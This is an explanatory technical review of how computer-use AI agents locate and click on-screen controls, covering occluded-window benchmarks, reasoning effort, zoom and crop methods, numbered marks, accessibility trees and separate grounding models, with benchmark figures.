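A user's desktop usually has several windows open, some partly covering others. In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) built such desktops artificially to control the overlap. They captured 585 real application windows on Microsoft Windows and collected 1,356 instructions with matching targets. A program then placed the windows on a standard desktop background of 2560 by 1440 pixels, putting chat programs near the edge and browsers near the middle, as people tend to do.

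The researchers tested five open models: SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI-G1. They began by changing one condition at a time:

- With up to 12 windows and the target fully visible, the three best models stayed between 70% and 80%. Clutter alone did little harm.
- With only 30% to 50% of the target visible, the accuracy of the same three models fell from above 75% to below 20%.
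- Windows with similar controls made little difference on their own.

The last result is weak evidence that models can tell similar controls apart. The program placed the similar windows behind the target's window, so a model could succeed by preferring whatever was in front. The researchers did this to test the effect of similarity without also covering the target, and they acknowledge that it may understate the difficulty.

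They then combined the conditions into five levels of difficulty. InfiGUI-G1 did best on most of the levels in the table below. The last column comes from a check of the benchmark's labels.

| Level | Windows | Visible part of the target | InfiGUI-G1's accuracy | Targets that could be clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 92.4% |
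| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | about 10–11% | 83.0% |

At level 3, most of the target is still visible and nearly all the labels are sound, yet the best model misses more than half the time. The same model scored above 80% on single windows. Level 5 measures the models less reliably, because about one target in six couldn't be clicked at all and 15.4% of the items had more than one acceptable answer. Bad labels can't explain a fall to 10%, but they make the exact figure doubtful.

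Two of UGround's mistakes involved overlapping content on the screen. In one, the instruction asked for the "Like" button in a video player at the front of the screen, but the model clicked an identical thumbs-up icon in the content behind it. In the other, a window covered part of a "Paste" menu item, and the model chose a fully visible icon elsewhere, although half of the "Paste" icon and some of its text were still visible.

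The better evidence on look-alikes comes from *ConClick*, where several models often chose the same wrong control. In a related case from GUI-Perturbed, a model mistook a pale button with faint text for a search box. Both studies used small, open models, so their results can't be carried over to leading models. Neither can the WinDeskGround results, and Zhao and colleagues tested only single clicks on still images. In live use, a model could first click the covered window to bring it to the front.

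### Whether more reasoning helps

Current models can write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can set how much effort goes into it. Anthropic found that on computer tasks, the Claude 4.6 models came close to their highest success rate at medium effort, which used about half the output tokens of high effort. Maximum effort was no more accurate than high. Anthropic attributes this to such tasks being "primarily perceptual rather than deeply logical". However, the models made fewer mistakes with low effort than with no reasoning, and so used fewer tokens in total.

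Anthropic measured whether models completed whole tasks, where reasoning also helps with planning and recovery, so its results are only indirect evidence of how reasoning affects a single click. The results also differ by model. Opus 4.7 scored best at the maximum effort setting, with high effort close behind.

Current models also seem to make perception errors on everyday questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, including counting the mugs in a picture. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge put the share at 72%. The largest cause, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, the error most similar to a bad click. Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a role in 16% of the failures the judge examined.

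The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the 73% isn't an error rate for ordinary use. Of the final questions, 58% included an image and none required a click.

Their comparison of effort levels is more useful here. The table shows how reliably three leading models answered at low effort and at the highest effort tested. The measure is strict because a model gets credit for a group only to the extent that it would answer all four variants correctly four times each.

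| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 72.3% → 90.1% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 67.9% → 73.1% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 53.8% → 74.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |

Across all 18 models, more effort raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on following strict constraints, but by 1.9 on counting objects and 2.0 on interpreting arrows and pointers. Some models did worse on vision with more effort. Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. The test had only 51 groups of vision questions, so changes of several points can easily be due to chance.

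A likely reason is that a model turns the image into visual tokens before it reasons, and reasoning can't restore detail that the tokens lack. This is an inference from how the models are built, but it fits the results of Liu and colleagues, in which models often found a target once they received a closer view of it.

Reasoning can still help a model work out which control an instruction refers to. For all three models in the table, increasing reasoning effort helped more on spatial questions than on visual ones. In GUI-Perturbed, written reasoning reduced UI-TARS-1.5's loss on relational instructions from 63.3 to 48.7 points. But reasoning made GTA1 worse under every condition, possibly because its developers trained it to output only coordinates. Wang and colleagues also saw reasoning mislead a model. Asked to click the Verizon image, it wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product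 details, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

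## Looking again before clicking: zoom, crops and repeated predictions

Extra reasoning does little to help a model click a target it can't see clearly. A harness can instead send the model an enlarged view of part of the screen, or have it make several predictions that a program then compares. Developers can add either method without training the model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the gains range from less than one point to 29. But both methods take extra time and money, and some zoom methods lower accuracy on screens where most targets are already large enough.

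### The zoom action step by step

Anthropic includes `zoom` in its current toolset and switches it on by default. Suppose a 4K screen (3840 by 2160 pixels) shows a 16-pixel checkbox centred at (3000, 1200). If the harness sends screenshots at 1920 by 1080, the checkbox is 8 pixels wide in them and centred at (1500, 600).

1. The model requests `zoom` with the region [1400, 560, 1560, 650]. These are the left, top, right and bottom edges in screenshot pixels.
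2. The harness doubles the numbers and captures that part of the real display at full resolution, from (2800, 1120) to (3120, 1300).
3. The harness scales the capture to its usual screenshot size and returns it. The checkbox is now 96 pixels wide, with its centre at (1200, 480).
4. The model replies with `left_click` at [1500, 600], the checkbox's position in the full screenshot.
5. The harness doubles these coordinates and clicks at (3000, 1200).

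In step 4, the model has to work out for itself where the enlarged checkbox lies in the full screenshot. The zoom shows the model what is in that area, but the click still has to land within 4 screenshot pixels of the checkbox's centre.

In step 2, the harness should capture the real display, because enlarging part of the screenshot it had already sent would only stretch the 8 blurred pixels. Enlargement can still help when it adds no detail. Yasser and Abrams (2025), in *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail*, gave Claude a full-size chart and asked which of two lines was higher at a point where they were about 8 pixels apart. Claude answered wrongly in 36 of 40 attempts without the tool and correctly in all 40 with it. Zooming added no new pixels, but an enlarged detail covers more of the 28-pixel patches from which Claude reads an image.

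Anthropic doesn't publish a figure for how much the zoom action improves clicks. The closest evidence is its ScreenSpot-Pro test, in which Python and image cropping helped the older Claude Mythos Preview far more than Mythos 5.

### Mapping a point from a crop back to the screen

In most research methods, the model points at a position inside the enlarged crop, and a program converts it:

x on screen = left edge of the region + (x in crop / crop width) × region width

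The same formula gives y from the top edge and the heights. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zoom in, Click out*, use it with positions between 0 and 1. In the checkbox example, the model would return (1200, 480), and the program would compute

x = 2800 + (1200 / 1920) × 320 = 3000
y = 1120 + (480 / 1080) × 180 = 1200.

Enlarging a crop reduces the effect of small errors. If the model points 12 pixels off in the enlarged crop, the real click lands 2 pixels off. The same error in the full screenshot would put the click 24 pixels off.

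Zooming also adds a new way for the harness to misplace a click. If the harness doesn't add the region's left and top edges, it clicks at (200, 80), near the top left corner of the screen. If it applies the formula to Claude's answer of (1500, 600), which already refers to the full screenshot, it clicks at (3050, 1220) and misses the checkbox by 50 pixels horizontally and 20 vertically.

### ScreenSeekeR and simple crops

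Li and colleagues tried several search methods when they introduced ScreenSpot-Pro in 2025. All of them used OS-Atlas-7B to locate the target.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct click | Predicts once on the full screenshot | 18.9% |
| Rewritten instruction | GPT-4o describes the target in more detail | 20.8% |
| Iterative Splitting | Cuts the image into quarters and continues in the one that holds the click | 31.0% |
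| Iterative Narrowing | Repeatedly crops to half the width and height around the click | 31.9% |
| ReGround | Makes one crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels around the first click and predicts again | 40.2% |
| ScreenSeekeR | Searches regions that GPT-4o proposes | 48.1% |

ScreenSeekeR uses GPT-4o's knowledge of software layouts. For the instruction "delete file or folder", GPT-4o proposed the File Explorer window, then the bar at its top, and predicted that the delete button would probably be next to "New". OS-Atlas located these areas and neighbouring elements on the screen. ScreenSeekeR widened the resulting boxes into candidate regions and ranked each region by how many boxes were centred in it, giving more weight to those near the middle. A box centred exactly in the middle counted as 1, and one centred at a corner counted as about 0.06.

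The program then cropped the best region and repeated the search inside it. Once the crop was small enough (1280 pixels), OS-Atlas predicted the target and GPT-4o checked the answer. If GPT-4o rejected it, the search moved on to the next region.

ReGround needs no second model and gained 21 points, compared with 29 for ScreenSeekeR. GPT-4o's guidance mattered most when the first click was far off. In the delete example, ReGround cropped around a bad first click and chose a file tab in a background window. The guidance also depended on a capable planner, and accuracy was only 26.0% when Qwen2-VL-72B replaced GPT-4o, because it often proposed vague areas such as "other tools".

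### RegionFocus, ZoomClick and MVP

Later methods mostly dropped the second model. *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) describes RegionFocus, which zooms in only when something seems wrong. In a live browser, it zooms in when a click has no effect or an action keeps failing. On a still screenshot, the program marks the predicted point with a pink star and asks the same model whether that point is correct.

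If the model rejects the point, it outputs a new one near the target. The program cuts out regions around that point, each typically half the screen's width and height, and the model predicts a click in each. The program then draws the candidates as stars on the screenshot, and the model chooses one. The program also marks previously tried points with stars, which worked better than listing their coordinates as text.

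RegionFocus raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 47.8% to 61.6%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score only from 26.8% to 32.1%. The method depends on the model to judge its own clicks and choose where to look, which may be why the larger model gained more.

In a separate test on web tasks, Luo and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model draw the region instead of naming a point, and its success rate fell from 43.2% to 28.1%. Anthropic's zoom action also relies on the model to choose the region, but the result may not apply to Claude, which is a far stronger model.

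The live trigger doesn't help with the most harmful misses. A click on Reset instead of Apply has an effect, so the harness detects no failure, and the settings are already lost.

ZoomClick, a method by Jiang and colleagues, zooms in on every item. The model first predicts a click on the full screenshot and one on each quarter of it. If a quarter's prediction lies close to the full-screen one, the search starts from the quarter's prediction. Otherwise, it starts from the full-screen one. The program then crops around the current point, asks the model for a new prediction, and repeats this with smaller crops until it reaches a minimum size. It measures every crop in the original screen's coordinates, so small errors don't build up. ZoomClick raised the accuracy of UI-Venus-72B, a large grounding model, on ScreenSpot-Pro from 61.9% to 73.1%.

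*MVP* (2025), short for Multiple View Prediction, is based on the observation that slight changes to a screenshot can make a model miss a target it would otherwise hit. It crops several views of the screen, gets an independent prediction from each and groups the predicted points by position, so that a bad prediction from one view matters less. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised GTA1-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 55.3% to 64.4%.

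### Why eight guesses don't give a better click

A simpler method is to ask the model the same question about the same screenshot several times. Liu and colleagues collected eight predictions per item from each of four models, with some randomness in the answers. The share of items with at least one correct prediction among the eight was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the share that the model's single most likely answer got right. Some of that gain is luck, since eight attempts have more chances to hit the target.

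To use this gain, a program has to pick the correct guess without knowing the answer. The researchers chose the medoid, the point with the smallest total distance to the other seven. This changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points, so it was no better than asking once.

When the most common answer was wrong, the correct point often appeared only once or twice among the eight predictions. If six predictions land on Reset and two on Apply, the medoid is on Reset. Repeating the prediction therefore tends to confirm a mistake that the model makes consistently. MVP and ReClick change the model's input between predictions, which gives it a chance to correct the mistake.

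### How ReClick compares its candidates

Zhang and colleagues designed ReClick to accompany ConClick, their method of training a model to tell targets from distractors. It works as follows:

1. The model predicts a first click on the full screenshot. The program also reads the model's attention, which indicates how strongly it connects each part of the image with the instruction.
2. The program divides the screenshot into four overlapping crops, each 60% of its width and height, and keeps the two with the highest attention scores. It adds a smaller crop, 40% of the width and height, around the first click.
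3. The program doubles the size of the three crops. The model predicts one click in each, and the program maps the clicks back to the screenshot, which gives four candidates.
4. For each candidate, the program calculates how likely the model would be to write those coordinates in each of the other views that contain the point. This cross-view likelihood leaves out the view that produced the candidate, because a model usually rates its own answer highly.
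5. The program measures spatial agreement, which is higher the closer a candidate lies to the others on average.
6. The program puts both measures on the same scale, adds them with equal weight and clicks the candidate with the highest total.

In the settings dialog from the section on kinds of misses, on a 2560 by 1440 screen, the centre of Apply is at (1220, 610) and the centre of Reset is at (1270, 610). Suppose the first click hits Reset, two crops lead to Apply, and the last crop gives a stray point at (2000, 1200). With positions expressed as fractions of the screen, the average distance to the other candidates is 0.177 for each Apply click, 0.179 for the Reset click and 0.507 for the stray point. Spatial agreement rules out the stray point but barely separates the two buttons. The choice between them therefore depends on cross-view likelihood, which can favour Apply if the model gives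 it a higher probability in the enlarged views.

ReClick raised ConClick-8B's accuracy from 66.0% to 72.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 100 more hits. Clicks on wrong elements fell from 30.3% to 25.9% of items. The gains were smaller on OSWorld-G (1.6 points, or 8 items) and MMBench-GUI L2 (1.0 point), and the OSWorld-G gain could easily be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from the two crops chosen by attention. Without them, accuracy was 66.3%, almost the same as with a single click. The scoring rule is probably part of the reason. With only two candidates, each view usually gives its own candidate the higher score, so the scores tie and the rule keeps the first click. A second look around the first click may still help, as ReGround's large gain suggests. Accuracy was 71.0% without cross-view likelihood and 72.2% without spatial agreement.

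### When zooming lowers accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also ran ZoomClick and MVP on the same models as ReClick:

| Benchmark | Model | Direct click | ZoomClick | MVP | ReClick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.7% | 57.2% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | GTA1-7B | 55.3% | 59.3% | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | ConClick-8B | 66.0% | 66.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 75.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
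| MMBench-GUI L2 | GTA1-7B | 83.9% | 80.8% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | ConClick-8B | 86.3% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 87.3% |

ZoomClick helped on ScreenSpot-Pro but scored 2 to 3 points below a direct click on MMBench-GUI L2, where the models already did well. On OSWorld-G, it lowered the scores of two of the three models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, models that were already better at clicking gained less from each of the three methods. The researchers tuned their own method but ran competing methods with fixed settings, so ReClick's lead is less certain than ZoomClick's losses on MMBench-GUI L2.

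Zooming can cause a miss when the crop doesn't contain the target. On a 2560 by 1440 screen, ReClick's crop around the first click reaches 512 pixels to either side and 288 above and below, so if the first click lands 600 pixels to the left of the target, the crop won't include it. Models that always output a point will then click something else, and nothing in the answer shows that the target was missing.

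A crop can also contain the target but leave out the surroundings that identify it. When Li and colleagues reduced ReGround's crop from 1024 to 512 pixels on a side, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 25.1%, even though targets would have appeared larger if the model enlarged the crop. Accuracy probably fell both because the smaller crop missed more targets and because it left out more of their surroundings.

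Distractors can also become more prominent when zooming crops out the rest of the screen. Jiang and colleagues ran UI-Venus-72B through four rounds of zooming on every ScreenSpot-Pro item and checked the click after each round. On some items the model started with the right control and moved to a wrong one as the crops got tighter. They collected these cases in a test set, GUIZoom-Bench, so that others can check whether a method stops zooming at the right point.

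Measuring the model's uncertainty first can avoid unnecessary zooms. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) samples several predictions and zooms only when they suggest high uncertainty. It reached 61.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro with UI-Venus-7B, which scores 50.8% on its own. As with ZoomClick, the gains were largest on high-resolution screens and smallest on ScreenSpot-V2. The method can't catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

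### What the extra looks cost

Zooming before a click adds a second image and another round trip between the harness and the model. In the checkbox example, the enlarged view costs about 1.1 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's full price. The harness usually resends earlier images with each request, so they are billed repeatedly in a long task. Zoom images also count towards the 20 images after which Anthropic applies a stricter size limit.

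Heavy use of zoom can greatly increase costs. Yasser and Abrams report that a zoom tool raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy on 100 difficult chart questions from 29% to 73%, but also raised the average cost per question from $0.08 to $0.95. Reading a chart can take many zooms, so zooming before a single click should cost much less.

Delay can matter more than price. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025), which introduces a competing method, measured RegionFocus at 5.7 seconds per item with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about ten times as long as a single prediction. Some items took up to 100 model calls. ReClick needs at most four full predictions, plus shorter calculations to compare the candidates. ZoomClick makes five predictions before it narrows the view, although a harness could run them in parallel.

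### Why tiles and grids didn't help

In its May 2026 advice, Anthropic recommended zoom for small targets. It reported no consistent gain from splitting the screenshot into quadrants or other tiles and sending them separately, or from the coordinate grid mentioned in the previous section. The company gave no figures and noted that results may vary with the situation.

Zoom and tiles both show the model smaller parts of the screen, but tiles cut from a screenshot that the harness has already shrunk contain no new detail. This may explain why tiles didn't have the same success as zoom. Anthropic doesn't state whether it cut its tiles from the original screen or enlarged them.

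Tiles also leave the model to find the relevant part of the screen. If the harness sends four quadrants, usually three lack the target, and a control on a boundary may be cut in half. Li and colleagues suggest such cuts explain why Iterative Splitting did slightly worse than crops centred on the click.

ZoomClick and ReClick use tiles in a more limited way. ZoomClick accepts a prediction from a quadrant only if it lies close to the full-screen prediction. ReClick's tiles overlap, so most controls near a boundary appear whole in at least one tile. It keeps only the two most promising tiles and checks their answers against the full screenshot. These results suggest that tiles can help when a program selects among them and compares the answers, although neither team tested its method on Claude.

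A grid adds position labels but doesn't make the target larger. If Claude misses a checkbox because it fills only a small part of one patch, the labels won't help, but zooming in spreads the checkbox over several patches. That would explain why Anthropic found zooming useful but not the grid, though the company hasn't published a test that compares them on the same clicks.

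## Avoiding the pixel guess: numbered marks, accessibility trees and separate grounding models

Even with zooming, the main model still has to write the click's coordinates. A harness can avoid that by numbering the controls so that the model only picks a number, by using the positions the operating system records for each control, or by passing a description of the target to a second model. Sometimes it can avoid using the mouse at all. Developers mostly adopted these methods when the leading models couldn't point reliably, and each method can still lead to clicks on the wrong control, for different reasons.

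### Picking a number instead of a point

In Set-of-Mark prompting, a program draws a labelled box or outline over each control before the model sees the screenshot. Take the settings dialog from the section on kinds of misses, with its small Apply and Reset buttons on a 2560 by 1440 screen:

1. A detector such as OmniParser finds the controls in the full-size screenshot and records a box for each.
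2. The program draws the boxes with numbers, say 14 on Apply, 15 on Reset and 16 on Cancel.
3. The model receives the marked screenshot and answers "14".
4. The harness looks up box 14 and clicks its centre, (1220, 610).

AutoControl's *New Features (2026-06-19)* (2026), the documentation of an open-source automation tool, describes a working version of this loop. AutoControl also gives the model a written legend that links each number to its box.

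*GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models play a bomb-defusal game, traces numbered marks to work by Yang and colleagues in 2023, when GPT-4V was the leading model. GPT-4V was bad at measuring positions but good at reading, so marks let it read a number instead. They also prevent most scaling mistakes, since the model never returns a coordinate for the harness to convert.

The detector then limits what the model can click. If it boxes 90% of the targets and the model picks the right label for 95% of those, the system hits about 86% of targets, and even a model that always picked the right label would hit only 90%. The annotators who checked OmniParser-v2 for *ConClick* found few false boxes, but they didn't count the controls it had missed. In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) ran OmniParser on Windows screenshots and found some boxes that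 were empty, covered only part of a control, contained several controls or surrounded plain text. If one box covers both Apply and Reset, a click at its centre lands in the gap between them.

Icons seem to be the weak point of the marking method. In the ScreenSpot-V2 results that *GTA1* lists, OmniParser-v2 scores 92.3% on desktop text but 60.9% on desktop icons and widgets. GTA1-7B, which predicts a point directly, scores 94.9% and 89.3%. Some of the gap may come from the model choosing the wrong label for an icon, not from the detector missing it. Across all platforms, OmniParser-v2 scores 80.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 87.6%, so by then at least one general-purpose model was more accurate than the marking method on easy screens.

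Marks also clutter the image. A shrunken screenshot of the settings dialog shows Apply at 20 by 10 pixels, so a readable number would cover the button or spill onto Reset. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a paper on scoring proposed clicks, avoids confusion over which mark belongs to which control by making a separate image for each candidate, with one red circle in each. That is practical for a few candidates but not for a hundred controls. A harness can instead send just two images, the marked screenshot and the unmarked one.

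Numbered marks prevent near misses, but a model that picks the wrong number clicks the middle of the wrong control. A model that points directly sometimes misses Apply by a few pixels and hits harmless background, whereas one that gives Reset's number by mistake presses Reset. Marks also provide no way to click a place that isn't a control, such as the gap between two letters.

### Marks against direct clicking in newer models

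*GPTNT* compared the two methods on the same images of the game. The model either chose a labelled mark or gave the coordinates of the thing to click. The last two columns give results for one kind of puzzle, Who's On First, which has a display and six buttons with words on them.

| Model | Marks, all puzzles | Coordinates, all puzzles | Marks, Who's On First | Coordinates, Who's On First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
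| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 44.6% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 68.8% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4% | 4.5% | 68.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 76.8% | 49.4% | 70.4% | 88.5% |
| InternVL 3.5 (38B) | 53.7% | 29.6% | 22.2% | 52.8% |

Every model did better overall with numbered marks than with coordinates, but four of the five did better with coordinates on the word buttons. This is probably because a labelled button already has text the model can find, and a second label beside it can confuse the model. Gemini's coordinate errors clustered on three puzzles with thin wires, where a mark removes the need for precise aim.

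The images measure only 640 by 480 pixels and show a bomb, so the scores don't carry over to desktop software. GPT-5.2's 4.5% also looks too low to result from inaccurate pointing. *GPTNT* attributes it to weak spatial grounding, but a mismatch in the coordinate convention, like the one that caused Gemini 3.7 Flash's 3.1% on PointerBench, could also explain it.

In the game, InternVL and Qwen also misread the marks, sometimes mistaking the colour of a mark for the colour of the object under it. A model using desktop software could similarly mistake a red box marking a text field for an error warning, since many programs outline a field in red when its contents are invalid.

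A harness can also number regions of the screen without using a detector. In *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) lay an 8 by 8 grid of numbered cells over the screenshot. The model names the cells that contain the target's left, top, right and bottom edges. The program crops and enlarges that area, repeats the question with a new 8 by 8 grid, and clicks the centre of the area the model names. On a 1280 by 720 screenshot, each first-round cell is 160 by 90 pixels. If the target fits in one cell, each second-round cell is about 20 by 11 pixels, small enough for most buttons.

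The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ScreenSpot from 20.8% to 62.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 24.0% to 65.3%. Some of that gain comes from the enlarged second view. When the researchers drew only axes and a grid and let the models answer in coordinates, GPT-4o reached 45.8% and Claude 49.8%.

Their largest gain was on ScreenSpot-V2, where Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 11.7% to 95.2%. Most of that gain probably comes from removing the same kind of mismatch, because the direct test asked for coordinates in pixels. On ScreenSpot, axes and a grid raised Gemini's score only from 15.6% to 20.3%, as one would expect if the model could see the target but reported its position on the wrong scale.

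There is little evidence that numbered marks help on ordinary screens when a current model clicks in its native coordinates. According to AutoControl's documentation, modern agents locate controls far more reliably with marks. That holds for the game images and for models that point badly. Anthropic's unsuccessful coordinate grid is only indirect evidence against marks, because a grid differs from numbered controls.

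### Clicking by name through the accessibility tree

Operating systems already keep an accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. The tree records each control's role, name and position. For the settings dialog, one entry would be a button named "Apply" that spans x = 1200 to 1240 and y = 600 to 620. The model can answer with the name or an identifier, and the harness clicks the centre of the recorded rectangle. On some systems the harness can activate the button directly, without moving the mouse.

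When a model picks its target from the accessibility tree, size and resolution stop mattering, because the entry for a 16-pixel checkbox is as easy to read as the entry for a large button. The tree also helps with unlabelled icons, since one that shows only a curved arrow may be named "Undo" there.

The accessibility tree contains only what a program exposes. Games, drawing canvases and many custom-built controls expose little or nothing, and a remote desktop window usually appears as a single image, whatever is running inside it. Other programs list their buttons without names, so the model sees many entries that all read "button". Reading a large window can also be slow, and some software doesn't prepare the tree until another program requests it. Chromium, the engine behind Chrome and many desktop programs, normally builds the full tree only once it detects assistive software, because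 keeping the tree current slows the program down.

*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes accessibility trees as bulky and presents a system that works from screenshots. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes the data in these trees as noisy, and its family of open computer-use models also relies on screenshots alone.

Positions in the tree can also be wrong. *GTA1* describes boxes that don't match the visible control because of animations, timing differences and rendering delays. Suppose the dialog has slid 25 pixels to the left, but the tree still holds the old position of Apply. The click lands 5 pixels beyond the button's right edge, in the gap before Reset. After a slide of 35 pixels, it lands on Reset.

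*GTA1* cleaned its training data by comparing each annotated box with the boxes that OmniParser found in the screenshot. It divided the area two boxes share by the area they cover together, and discarded a sample if no detected box reached 0.3. With the 25-pixel slide, the two boxes for Apply share 300 of 1,300 square pixels, or 0.23, so the check would reject the sample. A live harness could run a similar comparison before clicking, but it would have to run a detector.

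Whole-task results don't show how much the accessibility tree helps. Agashe and colleagues report that Agent S2, which uses only screenshots, completed 29.8% of the 154 Windows tasks in the WindowsAgentArena benchmark. Two older systems that also read the tree, NAVI and the first Agent S, completed 19.5% and 18.2%. But Agent S2 also had newer models and better planning. On the web tasks, NAVI completed 27.3% and Agent S2 completed 16.4%. This may be partly because web pages usually have detailed trees, but the number of web tasks is small.

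Models have since improved so much that the choice of input explains less of the difference in scores. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 15.8% with both screenshots and the accessibility tree. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52.7% with screenshots alone. That paper is about training on generated tasks, not the similarly named open models above.

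Screenshots can also leave out parts of the interface. Anthropic describes dropdown menus on web pages that the operating system draws outside the area the browser captures. The model can't see these menus, so its failure to use them can look like a clicking error. Anthropic suggests that the model use the keyboard, run JavaScript or change the page's underlying structure directly. A harness that reads the page's structure can operate these menus, while a model that relies on screenshots can't, however accurately it clicks.

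### A planner that describes and a model that points

A harness can also split the work between two models. A planner takes in the screenshot and writes an instruction such as "click the blue Submit button", and a grounding model, trained mainly to locate things, turns the instruction and the screenshot into a click point. In *GTA1*'s example, the user wants a larger font for all italic words in a document. The planner opens the Find and Replace dialog by pressing Ctrl+H, a keyboard shortcut that needs no grounding. It then writes an instruction to click the dialog's "Format..." button, and the grounding model supplies the coordinates.

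Agent S2 has three ways of carrying out an action. For most clicks it uses a visual grounding model. To select text, the planner gives the first and last words of the passage, and a text-recognition program finds where they are. For spreadsheets, the planner gives cell names and values, and a program writes them into the sheet without using the mouse. Entering values by cell name would have avoided the Excel error in the first section, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet dragged over column C instead of column D, though the planner could still name the wrong cells.

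The fairest comparison uses the same main model with and without the extra parts. On OSWorld, with a limit of 50 actions per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 26.0% of tasks through Anthropic's own computer-use tool and 34.5% as the planner in Agent S2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 22.0% and 33.7%.

Agent S2's results aren't due to its separate grounding model alone. It also has a manager that divides the task into subgoals and revises them, and a store of past experience. Agashe and colleagues tested the mixture of grounding methods separately on 65 tasks. With a limit of 50 actions, it raised success from 33.85% to 38.46%, or three more tasks. With a limit of 15, it added two tasks. Differences that small could be chance. In a further test, Agent S2 did better with either of two 7-billion-parameter grounding models locating the click targets than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing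 so.

*GTA1* reports a much larger effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 20.1% of OSWorld tasks alone and 45.2% with GTA1-7B as its grounding model. The combined system also sampled eight proposals from o3 at each step and used a judge to choose one, but it still completed 43.4% without this sampling. It also used Agent S2's set of actions, which may have contributed to the improvement.

For current products, the more relevant comparison is with a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to operate computers. On its own, it completed 42.9% of OSWorld's roughly 370 tasks, with a limit of 200 actions instead of 100. Given the margin of error of about 5 points, training o3 to click worked about as well as using a separate grounding model to make up for what ordinary o3 lacked.

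The later development of Agent S also shows that a component which helped one generation of models can hold back the next. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Agent S2 with GPT-5 as the main model. It scored 48.8% with its manager, the high-level planner, 57.9% without it, and 62.6% after they added a coding agent that edits files by writing programs. Average time per task fell from about 39 minutes to 15. They argue that a separate high-level planner is now unnecessary and sometimes harmful, because its subgoals go out of date. This result concerns the division between two levels of planning, not the one between planning and pointing.

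By mid-2026, single models had matched such systems. *SCALECUA* reports OSWorld scores of 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.7% for its own model, which has only 9 billion parameters and does both the planning and the clicking. The scores come from different set-ups, so they are weak evidence of which model is better. But they make it hard to argue that a system needs a separate grounding model to do well.

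Using separate models for planning and clicking can still make sense if the best available planner clicks badly or if clicks have to be cheap. For some advanced workflows, Anthropic recommends a reasoning model to plan and Sonnet or Haiku to click. In its tests, Sonnet 4.6 had fewer near misses than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 closed most of that gap, which removes much of the reason for dividing the work.

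### When the description fits two buttons

The grounding model's only information about which element to click is the planner's written instruction. Suppose the planner chooses Apply in the settings dialog and writes "click the button to the left of Cancel". Both Apply and Reset are to the left of Cancel, and Reset is nearer. The grounding model reasonably interprets the instruction as meaning Reset and clicks it, and the user loses their settings. A single model that had chosen Apply would not have had to describe the button in words that another model could misread.

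Such descriptions often went wrong when Jandial and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write many instructions for the same control. The model invented details and used words like "next to" and "between" loosely. Descriptions that relied only on relative position, such as "icon between list and sidebar", often fitted more than one control. The researchers removed the bad descriptions with several rounds of automatic checks and a manual review, and added visual details to make the vague ones specific. A planner in a live task normally has no such checks.

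Models missed controls even when the instructions correctly identified them. The final test has 1,712 such instructions for controls in 100 Windows screenshots, about 17 per control. The researchers chose controls that were easy to confuse with others but large and clearly visible, so small size explains few of the misses. Operator, OpenAI's first computer-use product, clicked outside the target on 13.5% of instructions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 20.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 28.4%. Rewording an instruction without changing which features it mentioned caused far fewer misses than changing whether it named the control, described its look or placed it relative to a neighbour.

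Operator handled varied descriptions better than UI-TARS-1.5, even though it scores lower on ScreenSpot-Pro (36.6% versus 61.6%). A developer choosing a grounding model should therefore test it on descriptions that the actual planner produces.

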